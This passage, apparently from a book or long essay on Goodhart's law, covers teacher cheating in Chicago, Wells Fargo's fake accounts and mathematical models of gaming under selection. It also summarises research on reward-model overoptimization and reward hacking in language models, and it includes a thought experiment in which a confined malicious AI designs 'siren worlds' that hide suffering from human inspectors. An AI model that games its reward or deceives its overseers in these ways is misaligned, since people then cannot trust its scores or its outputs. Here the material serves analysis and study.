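A supervised retest of over 100 classes in 2002 gave strong evidence that the method worked. The classes most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, twice the city average. On the retest a few weeks later, their gain fell to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but normal answers kept their gains, which were 20.6 points on the first test and 21.1 on the retest.

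In 1996, Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum standard. In classes one standard deviation below average, each policy raised cheating by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1% per test. Cheating did not change significantly in strong classes, nor did it rise significantly across all classes taken together. How hard it was to cheat also mattered. Teachers whose classes contained two grades, and so took two different tests, were 65% less likely to cheat, while those who supervised their own pupils' tests were about 50% more likely to.

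The reform is mainly evidence about stakes, because it attached consequences to a test that pupils were already taking. The rise in cheating among weak classes fits the argument, since their teachers had the most honest work to do to reach the standard. The same pattern would also appear because strong classes were mostly past the standard already and had nothing to gain by cheating. Being close to the target probably mattered too. In earlier work, Jacob and Levitt found that teachers cheated most for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, many of whom needed only a little help to reach the norm. To test the effect of the target's height separately, Chicago would have had to require 15% in some schools and 30% in similar ones, with the same penalty for missing it.

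### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo set its retail branches goals for the number of products they sold, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, and generally raised the goals each year. The bank's independent directors investigated the results in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The broadcaster KQED quotes a passage in which managers called the goals "50/50 plans", because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Employees sold people accounts they didn't need, and some opened accounts without asking the customer. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

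The directors' consultants found that allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and that allegations per employee nearly tripled. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial amount fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The goals grew somewhat more slowly from 2013. Allegations then fell, and the share of funded accounts passed 95% by 2016.

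This is the most direct evidence here that gaming rises with the level of the target, but it is not an experiment. The number of allegations depends on people's willingness to report misconduct as well as on how much occurs. The later improvement also came after the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices and the bank put more effort into stopping them. The fall in funded accounts is harder to explain this way because it began years before the exposure.

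Rewards rose with sales too. In early 2012, a banker could earn an extra $250 a quarter for about nine qualifying sales a day and $800 for thirteen. However, employees who admitted misconduct seldom mentioned bonuses. They usually blamed pressure from managers to meet the goals. In some areas, managers called several times a day to ask about sales. Wells Fargo's directors concluded that pressure was the main cause of the misconduct. Employees had an obvious reason to blame pressure, but the directors also found other evidence for it.

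The bank tried to make gaming harder by checking whether customers put money into their new accounts. Some employees got round the check by moving a customer's money from an existing account into the new one, or by depositing their own money and then withdrawing it. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't ask customers about the service. Each check made faking a sale more work, but the extra work was small compared with finding another customer who wanted an account.

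Regional managers also complained that the bank calculated each new goal from the previous year's sales, including what they called "junk" accounts. Suppose customers want 100 new accounts a year and the bank always asks for 10% more than it sold the year before. If the branches start from 100 and meet every goal, they open 110 accounts in the first year, 121 in the second and 133 in the third. The number of unwanted accounts rises from 10 to 21 to 33, although honest sales are no harder to make than before.

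## What a search for the highest score finds

A search that generates candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score can end up with a gamed candidate, even though it never decides to cheat as an employee who fakes a sale does. Rarity affects the search much as effort affects the employee. If one candidate in a thousand reaches a score honestly, the search needs about a thousand attempts to find one. Whether a high target favours gaming depends on what share of the candidates above it got there by gaming.

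### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

A thought experiment from 2014 involves such a search over whole futures. People have locked up a superintelligent AI that secretly wants to do harm. They allow it only to design future worlds and supply a plan for creating each one. Human inspectors study the designs, and if they approve one, its plan works exactly as described. The AI can therefore do harm only through its choice of designs.

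The inspectors judge each world by criteria that include their values, their first impressions, the questions they ask next, the statistics they use to summarise what they see and any tricks they have for finding out what is really going on. Together these criteria are a proxy for how good the world is. A world contains far more than any inspection can cover, so the AI can design a siren world, which satisfies every criterion but hides enormous suffering everywhere the inspection doesn't reach.

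Any siren world that the AI could design is one of the possible worlds, so a search through all of them would find it even if no AI designed it and nobody intended harm. Siren worlds are probably rare, though, because they need both suffering and something to conceal it, while a happy world needs only happy people. Most of the worlds that inspectors would find acceptable may therefore really be good.

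The thought experiment allows for this but predicts that the very highest scores will go to a marketing world, in which everything serves to impress the inspectors. Such a world need not hide any malice, but it may be terrible in ways the inspectors don't check. Its people might announce all day how happy they are, because each announcement raises the score, while people in a good world have better things to do. Extra checks don't remove the problem. If the inspectors reject most worlds on a summary, put the rest through an automated test and then briefly look at the survivors, the winner will be the world that does best at all three.

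The argument for this is a thought experiment in which two superintelligent AIs compete. One has a group of happy, independent people whom it doesn't force to do anything. The other has a group of puppets that look human and can appear to do or feel anything. A human observer who can't tell the people from the puppets scores both groups on a scale that both AIs know in advance. Which AI can get the higher score?

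The puppets can copy anything the happy people do, so the second AI can always at least match the first AI's score. It wins if some behaviour would score higher than anything free and happy people would actually do. Suppose the scale counts smiles per hour. Both groups may reach a target of 15, and making people happy is a good way to reach it, but only the puppets can reach a target of 500.

The contest assumes that the observer can't tell puppets from people. One commenter suggested requiring the AI to present its designs in a form that people could read like source code, which would show whether the inhabitants were puppets. If the observer can check that, the puppets can no longer copy everything that counts, and the second AI may lose. Even if the contest succeeds, it shows only how high the best puppet world could score, not how often a search would find one.

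### The dispute over narrower searches

Commenters pressed this point. If the inspectors raise the passing score from "pretty good" to "astonishing", they accept fewer good worlds but also fewer bad ones, so why should the proportion of good worlds fall? If we divide the acceptable worlds into many equal groups, the groups must on average contain the same proportion of good worlds as the whole.

The author replied that the proportion matters less than whether the search includes any siren or marketing world at all. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random search through 10¹⁰¹ worlds will almost certainly include an acceptable world, since it should find about ten. It has only about a one in 10¹⁹ chance of including a siren or marketing world. A search through 10¹²¹ worlds should include about ten siren or marketing worlds too.

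The author had in mind a search that keeps the world with the highest score. If siren and marketing worlds always outrank acceptable ones, a single siren or marketing world among 10²¹ acceptable worlds would win. The larger search therefore gives a much worse result, even though the population hasn't changed. At first the critic wasn't persuaded, because both searches draw from the same population, in which acceptable worlds outnumber the dangerous ones by 10²⁰ to one. That objection would hold if people chose at random among the acceptable worlds they found.

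The critic's deeper objection was that the world that scores highest on the inspection criteria, though probably not the best possible one, isn't necessarily worse than an average acceptable world. Among acceptable worlds, the score might be unrelated to how good they really are, and choosing the highest score would then be no better or worse than choosing at random. The critic added that this is, if anything, too pessimistic, because people designed the criteria to track what they want.

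The author answered that appearances compete with substance for resources. If people want both apples and bananas but the criteria count only bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples, because apple trees would take up land that could grow bananas. Another commenter objected that some good things occur together. For instance, a world with the lowest possible infant mortality would probably also have clean water and good hospitals, whether or not anyone asked for them.

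Both sides made assumptions about the population of candidates. The reply about search size holds only if siren and marketing worlds outrank all the others, while the critic's alternative requires the score to be unrelated to which worlds are good. A simpler population shows which assumption matters.

### Which tail is heavier

Suppose that 99% of the candidates in a search are honest and 1% are gamed. Honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gamed scores also have mean 0, since many exploits fail, but their standard deviation is 2, because an exploit that works can raise the score a lot. Also suppose that an honest candidate's true value equals its score and a gamed candidate's true value is zero.

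| Score threshold | Attempts per honest candidate above it | Attempts per gamed candidate above it | Gamed share | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 630 | 7% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 750 | 1,500 | 33% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 4,400 | 88% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 16,000 | 99.5% | 0.02 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 multiplies the attempts needed to find an honest candidate by about 80,000, but those needed to find a gamed one by only about 26. The two kinds take equally many attempts to find at a threshold of about 3.3, where half the candidates above the threshold are gamed.

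Write T(t) for the tail of a distribution, meaning the share of candidates that score above t, and let p be the share of all candidates that are gamed. The odds that a candidate above the threshold is gamed are then

(p / (1 − p)) · (T_gamed(t) / T_honest(t)).

The first factor is how common gaming is overall. Raising the threshold doesn't affect it, so any change in the gamed share comes from the ratio of the two tails. If both kinds of candidate have the same distribution of scores, the ratio is 1 and the gamed share stays at 1% at every threshold, which is the critic's case. If gamed scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, the ratio falls as the threshold rises, and only about one in 70,000 of the candidates above a threshold of 2 is gamed. The share rises only if the gamed tail falls more slowly than the honest one. This condition settles the dispute in principle, but whether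 the share rises in a real search depends on the tails of that search.

The rarity of gamed candidates gives less protection than it seems to. If one candidate in a million is gamed instead of one in a hundred, the crossover rises only from 3.3 to 5.9, because honest scores follow a normal distribution and the tail of that distribution falls very fast.

The gamed share can rise with the threshold even if gamed scores are no more spread out than honest ones. Suppose gaming adds 1 point to an honest score, so that both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 but the gamed mean is 1 point higher. With 1% of candidates gamed, the gamed share above thresholds of 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 7%, 15%, 30% and 53%. This rise depends on honest scores becoming rarer by a growing factor with each extra point, which is the cost argument's first premise, that honest work gets steeply harder, restated in terms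 of rarity. If honest scores followed an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks by the same factor with each point, the bonus would multiply the number of gamed candidates above every threshold by 2.7, and the gamed share would stay at 2.7%. If the tail shrank more slowly still, the share would fall back towards 1% as the threshold rose.

Best-of-n sampling raises the threshold without anybody choosing to, because the winner of a larger sample tends to have a higher score. In the original mixture, where gamed scores have a standard deviation of 2, the winner is gamed roughly 10% of the time for a sample of 100, roughly 40% for 1,000, and roughly 90% for 10,000.

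When a score has a maximum, as with the forty tests, the share of top scores that were gamed is the share of perfect scores that came from stored answers.

### When every score is part value and part error

Another way to model an imperfect proxy leads to a much more cheerful conclusion. Let V be the true value of a candidate and X the evaluator's error, and let the score be

U = V + X.

Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The errors are now twice as spread out as the true values, which looks at least as bad as the mixture. But the expected true value at a given score is the score times V's share of the variance:

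E[V | U] = U · 1² / (1² + 2²) = U / 5.

A candidate with a score of 5 is worth 1 on average, and one with a score of 10 is worth 2. Four-fifths of the score is error, but this fraction is the same at every score, so choosing a higher-scoring candidate always increases the expected value.

The reason is that a candidate can combine value with error. Under these distributions, the unlikelihood of a true value v and an error x, measured by the logarithm of how much less probable they are than 0 and 0, is

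v²/2 + x²/8.

A score of 10 made entirely of error has an unlikelihood of 12.5, and one made entirely of value has 50. The least unlikely combination is v = 2 and x = 8, which has 10. Very large errors are so rare that a high-scoring candidate is more likely to be fairly good as well than to have reached its score through error alone. This is like the student whose gamed points got harder to earn in the same way as honest ones, so that a higher target left the gamed share unchanged.

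In the mixture, every candidate is either honest, with no error, or gamed, with no value, so none can reach a score of 10 by combining a value of 2 with an error of 8. The errors therefore depend on the values, although both are light-tailed. If the same values and errors were independent, true value would keep growing with the score.

Which model fits better depends on the exploit. The additive model suits flattery, because a language model can flatter its reader and also answer correctly, so the flattery adds to the score of a good answer. It suits the date converter less well, because returning stored answers is an alternative to converting dates. One critic of the additive model gave the example of an expert who judges research proposals. The expert's errors may look like random noise on ordinary proposals, but a proposal written with superhuman skill to manipulate the expert breaks the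 usual relation between rating and quality altogether.

Even if errors are independent of true value, the additive model is unsafe when errors have a heavier tail. Suppose V is still normal, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for large x. An error above 20 is then only eight times rarer than an error above 10, so a very high score usually comes almost entirely from error. Among candidates scoring above a large threshold t, the expected true value is about 3/t, or roughly 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.03 at a threshold of 100, so with a high enough threshold the search selects almost entirely for error.

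### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit the effect of a reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) · T(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0,

which means that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. A tail of 1/x³ is heavy, while normal and exponential tails are not.

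Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For any number M and any positive ε, there is a distribution P whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from Q is below ε. When scores are heavy-tailed, a model's average score can therefore rise without limit while the model barely changes, as measured by KL divergence.

A new model can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the reference model by giving extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more often. Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³ for every x from 1 upwards, which makes its average score 1.5. It then scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. If a new model does so 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its average rises by about 15, since those outputs score 1,500 on average. The KL divergence is about 0.15. The reference model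 scores above a million only once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A new model that does so once in 100,000 outputs also raises its average by about 15, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003.

More generally, raising the average by about c this way means producing scores above t with a probability of about c/t, and the divergence is roughly

(c / t) · log(1 / T(t)).

For the tail 1/x³, the logarithm is 3 log t, which grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. For an exponential tail, the logarithm is t, and the divergence stays near c. For a normal tail, it is about t²/2, so choosing more extreme outputs makes the divergence larger. An exponential fall-off is therefore the boundary between tails where the divergence shrinks and tails where it grows.

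Kwa and colleagues also prove that, if the true value is light-tailed, a model that has barely diverged from the reference model has barely changed in average true value (Theorem 2). Together, the two results mean that a model can have an enormous average score, almost no divergence and no more true value than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the true value only returns to its starting level. That wastes the training but isn't a disaster unless the reference model was itself dangerous. Theorem 3 extends the argument to language models, whose rewards depend only on the finished text.

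Here, divergence measures how hard it is to raise the average score. If true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by m takes a divergence of at least m²/2, or 112.5 for 15 points. Gaming can raise the average score by the same amount with almost no divergence. Gaming is therefore easier for any increase in the average score, so there is no crossover point.

This result shows only that such a model exists. Training may not find it, because an output that the reference model produces once in 10¹⁸ tries is unlikely ever to appear in training and be rewarded. Kwa and colleagues add that many other models also score very well under the penalty. They think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and might increase true value too.

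They consider gaming more likely when developers cap the divergence at a fixed level. In a toy model of this case, a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it games the reward and how extreme the gaming is. Suppose its ordinary answers are worth 1 and it games 1% of the time for a reward of 10,000, so that gaming contributes 100 to its average. To game more extremely without exceeding the cap, it has to save divergence elsewhere. Gaming a tenth less often would lower the average by 10, while letting every ordinary answer fall from 1 to 0 would lower it by only about 1. The system therefore sacrifices quality first, and the higher its average score already is, the smaller the share of that score it loses by doing so.

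### Two theorems about thresholds

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler search, without a KL penalty, that accepts every candidate scoring at least a threshold t. What happens to E[V | X + V ≥ t] as t rises again depends on the tail of the error.

Theorem 5 is the bad case. It makes four assumptions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If two independent errors add up to something huge, this is almost always because one of them is huge, not because both are fairly large.
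- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X, in the sense that t^p · T_V(t) / T_X(t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, the expected true value of the accepted candidates returns to E[V], the population average. The accepted candidates all have very high scores, but on average they are no better than candidates chosen at random.

The last condition matters because the winners' average true value can rise even as a larger share of them are gamed. Suppose that errors have a tail of 1/t³ and true values have a slightly lighter tail of 1/t^3.5. At a threshold of 100, about 9% of the accepted candidates owe their scores mainly to true value, and at 10,000 only about 1% do. But each of those candidates is worth more than the threshold, so the average true value rises from about 14 to about 140, even though the share that owe their scores to error rises from 91% to 99%.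 This might be fine for a venture investor who can absorb a hundred failures for each enormous success, but not for a company that submits a single program. The theorem requires p > 1 to rule out such cases.

Theorem 6 is the good case. It also assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean, but now the error's tail has to satisfy

T_X(t + 1) / T_X(t) → 0.

If V has no upper limit and the probability of an error falls by an ever larger factor with each extra point, as it does for a normal distribution, then V's expected value grows without bound as the threshold rises. An exponential tail doesn't meet this condition because it falls by the same factor each time. The result holds even if large true values are much rarer than large errors, as in the normal example, where the expected value was only a fifth of the score.

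A related result (Theorem 4) covers the KL penalty. The ideal model multiplies each old probability by a factor of e^(U/β), which splits into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If value V and error X are independent and light-tailed, e^(X/β) has no effect on the distribution of V, so true value rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. Part of the divergence still comes from raising the error, which adds no true value. Weakening the penalty increases true value without limit.

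El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal is decisive. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Catastrophic Goodhart is the weak kind. They study the correlation between the measure and the goal as people optimise the measure, but this correlation is not always a good guide to how much of the goal people get. In the additive example with normal value and error, the correlation between score and true value is 0.45 over all candidates but only about 0.1 among those that score above 10. These top candidates still have an average true value of about 2.1, against 0 for the population, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation among them might wrongly conclude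 that the score had become nearly useless.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Developers could use Theorems 5 and 6 to predict what to expect if they knew the tails of their own reward models' errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, a small language model. They couldn't measure true value directly, so they could observe only the distribution of the total reward. They argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the total reward heavy-tailed too.

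They first gave the reward models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). The Pythia model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They then used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, and these rewards also looked roughly normal. The second test is more relevant because developers would start training from a model that writes sensible text, not random tokens.

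Sampling reveals little about outputs that turn up less than once in thousands of tries. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran a search that changes a text token by token to raise its reward, using a method that other researchers had developed to break the safeguards of language models. The best text it found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for Llama's own texts, but its probability under Llama was only about e^(−1,340). A model that gave this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. With the same divergence, a model could instead give only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's own answers, which would raise the reward far more.

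This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, at least from exploits this search could find. There are more than 10^2000 possible token sequences, so nobody can rule out a text with a vastly higher reward. Both reward models are also small and old by current standards, and a reward from a test suite, a user's purchases or a trading account might have different tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy tails are common in the real world and expect that future sources of reward may have them too.

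A reward model that reads texts of limited length cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because it has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to its limit. A low ceiling prevents catastrophic Goodhart, since no output can then have an enormous reward, but it can distort the task when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system whose reward is capped at a certain profit gets the same reward for a trade that makes ten times that profit as for one that makes a thousand times.

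A different penalty can also remove the loophole of Theorem 1. Chi-squared divergence averages, over the reference model's outputs, the square of how far the ratio of new to old probability is from 1. It punishes huge increases in probability much more severely than KL divergence. If the error has a finite variance, then the average error can rise by at most

√(chi-squared divergence) × (standard deviation of the error under the reference model).

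In the earlier example, making a one-in-a-billion output happen 1% of the time gives a KL divergence of 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. A chi-squared penalty therefore strongly discourages such outputs, but it makes rare brilliant answers just as hard to reach, so it is most useful when the reference model is already capable.

### When the error depends on the value

The reassuring results all assume that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues admit that this seems false in practice. They cite earlier experiments in which small reward models gave high scores to worse and worse outputs as optimisation pressure rose. This shouldn't have happened if the errors were light-tailed and independent. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent, since the features that raise the error may also be features that people dislike.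 They also allow that those reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models.

Independence cannot be replaced by the milder assumption that the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, so that the reward model has no bias for or against good outputs. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Let V be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is then noisy about ordinary outputs and perfectly accurate about exceptional ones.

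This ruins the search, even though it should be an improvement on an evaluator that is equally noisy about everything. An output can score above 5 either by being worth more than 5 or by being ordinary and getting a lucky error, and the lucky outputs outnumber the excellent ones by nearly 20,000 to one. With independent errors, some outputs worth 2 or 3 also got lucky errors, and those outputs made the average true value grow with the score. Here, no output worth 2 or 3 can score above 3. As the threshold rises, the expected true value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because an ordinary output worth nearly 1 needs slightly less luck than one worth 0. Their point still holds, since the true value stops growing however high the threshold goes.

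The example also shows that the search was protected in the additive model because the evaluator overrated good outputs as much as mediocre ones, which kept the good ones ahead. An evaluator that checks good outputs more carefully than mediocre ones loses this protection unless it also catches the mediocre outputs that have received high scores.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) tries to replace the independence assumption with a more general one. When the error is light-tailed, it finds "benign Goodhart", in which true value keeps growing although its correlation with the measure falls to zero. This can't hold for every kind of dependence, since the errors in both the mixture and the counterexample are light-tailed and true value still fails to keep growing. When true value is light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed, dropping independence worsens the result from weak to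 strong Goodhart. In this case, an error with a somewhat lighter but still heavy tail makes expected true value fall to zero faster, whereas under independence a heavier tail is worse. Developers who measured only how heavy the error's tail was, and not how the error varied with true value, could therefore misjudge which of two reward models was safer to optimise.

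## Reward models under rising optimisation pressure

Researchers can test how a reward model's errors behave under optimisation pressure by pushing its score up and checking whether a second measure of quality, which nobody optimises, also rises. Human ratings are the obvious second measure, but these experiments need so many that they usually cost too much.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated the preferences of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as correct by definition. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning,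 and scored the results with both that model and the gold model.

As optimisation increased, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, giving it 0.23, while its gold score was 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris. The small model gave it 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. The highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

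Results for a single question vary erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The riddle also shows a limit of the method, since the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. The gold model is a proxy for human judgement, and the experiment can't detect mistakes that both reward models make.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. They set the average gold score R to zero for the original model and fitted one formula for each method:

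- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. The best-of-n formula, chosen using samples of up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the results well for samples of up to 60,000. The other formula can't be right at the very start, where it makes the curve infinitely steep, but it fitted the rest better than the alternatives tried.

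For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for easy arithmetic, the gold score changes at a rate of 1 − 0.5d as d increases, so it rises until d reaches 2 and falls afterwards. For any α and β, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
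| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The peak is quite flat. Sampling seven times the optimal number of answers loses only 5% of the gain, and it takes 24 million samples to lose all of it.

The small reward model's score grew roughly in proportion to d. If it gains 1.2 points per unit of d, the gold score at first rises by 0.83 for each extra point of the small model's score. At d = 1 it rises by only 0.42, and at d = 2 it stops rising. Beyond d = 2, the gold score falls as the small model's score rises. A developer who sees only the small model's score would see a steady rise throughout.

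Gao and colleagues suggest a different cause for each coefficient. Ordinary noise in the reward model makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy from the beginning, which affects α. Independent normal noise can't explain the later fall, as the additive model of value and error showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so β, mainly to outputs becoming less and less like the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

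Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is βd. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. A better reward model therefore allows more optimisation before quality falls, but the formula still has a peak. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

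Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable systems always game more. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warn that neither model was capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, so their curves may not hold for systems that are.

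"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods, since reinforcement learning ended up with a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though the paper cautions that this may depend on the settings used.

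Developers can also periodically train a new reward model on fresh judgements. If they divide the same total d into k equal rounds, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.36 to about 3.2. This assumes that each new reward model is as good on the new outputs as the first was on the old ones, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

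### One peak or several

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked whether the curve must have this shape. They studied methods that choose among a model's outputs without retraining it, and replaced each output's score by its percentile u, the share of the model's ordinary outputs that score lower. Let r(u) be the average true value of outputs at percentile u. For best-of-n, the average true value of the winner is

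f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1.

Suppose that r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, so true value follows the score closely up to about the 95th percentile, then drops to zero at the top. The formula gives f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100). A single random answer has an average true value of 0.49. The average rises to 0.82 for the highest-scoring of 10 answers, then falls to 0.49 for the highest-scoring of 100 and 0.09 for the highest-scoring of 1,000. It peaks at n = 10, even though true value rises with the score over about 95% of the model's answers.

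Khalaf and colleagues call the point where average true value peaks the hacking threshold. Their main theorem covers methods, including best-of-n, that meet two conditions. More pressure must make higher percentiles relatively more likely, and its effect on the logarithm of each percentile's probability must increase smoothly with the percentile. For these methods, average true value either moves in one direction as pressure rises or turns exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady improvement, so it doesn't make reward hacking inevitable for every imperfect reward model.

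The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it doesn't hold for every true value that is bounded and never negative. Suppose that answers are worth 1 if their scores fall between the top 5% and the top 20%, or between the top 0.05% and the top 0.2%, and 0 otherwise. The highest-scoring of n answers is then worth 0.51 on average for n = 10, 0.14 for n = 100, 0.47 for n = 1,000 and less than 0.01 for n = 10,000, so average value peaks twice. Something like this could happen if a fairly common exploit outranks good answers, brilliant answers outrank that exploit, and a rarer exploit outranks them all. For best-of-n, the result does hold when true value changes direction at most once as the score percentile rises. Without an assumption like this, a developer who stops when quality starts to fall can't be sure that it won't recover.

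Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, much as Gao and colleagues had done, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some of the small models, the larger model's score showed the familiar rise and fall as optimisation increased. Others matched the larger model's preferences so poorly that the best policy was not to optimise at all.

They also tested a gentler rule that favours high-scoring answers without always choosing the top one. When the reward model was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, this rule gave about 10% more true value than best-of-n for samples of about 50 or more. But a developer needs true scores for a sample of answers to set the rule's strength, and may lack them for high-scoring answers.

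### Training, selection and prompts

Developers can raise a model's score by training it, selecting among its outputs or rewriting the standing instructions (the prompt) it receives with every request. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares these three methods in a calculation with only five possible outputs and two flawed evaluators.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Score from evaluator A | Score from evaluator B |
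|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true value at the start is 0.31. Evaluator A makes its worst mistakes on the rare outputs d and e. With this evaluator, best-of-n raises true value to 0.68 at n = 8, but by n = 100 it has fallen to 0.29, which is worse than no selection. An idealised version of training reaches about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 under the strongest pressure Wahi tried. His stand-in for prompting can shift the probabilities only in one direction and by a limited amount. It ends at 0.60 because it can't put all the probability on output e.

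Evaluator B makes its big mistake on output a, which the model already produces half the time, so selection and training lower true value from the start. The limits on prompting don't help. B's average score reaches 0.87 while true value falls to 0.04.

Evaluator A is an extreme case of the first premise, that honest work gets steeply harder as the target score rises. The best honest output scores 0.80 and takes about six draws to find. No honest output scores higher, however many draws are taken, so any target above 0.80 leaves only outputs d and e. That premise isn't needed to explain evaluator B. Output a takes two draws on average and nothing else scores as high, so gaming is the easy route from the start.

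Wahi also shows that a change with a larger KL divergence isn't necessarily more dangerous. In the example, an evaluator overrates one of three initially equally likely outputs by a full point. A change with a divergence of 0.28 moves probability away from the overrated output, while a change with a divergence of only 0.013 raises that output's probability from 33% to 40% and so makes the overestimate worse.

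Wahi reports one case from his own earlier work with prompts, though he ran no new experiments on language models. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. A small change of wording thus produced a large gain, but nobody tried to reach 80% by making the explanations better, so we can't compare the effort the two approaches require.

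### When the score ignores correctness

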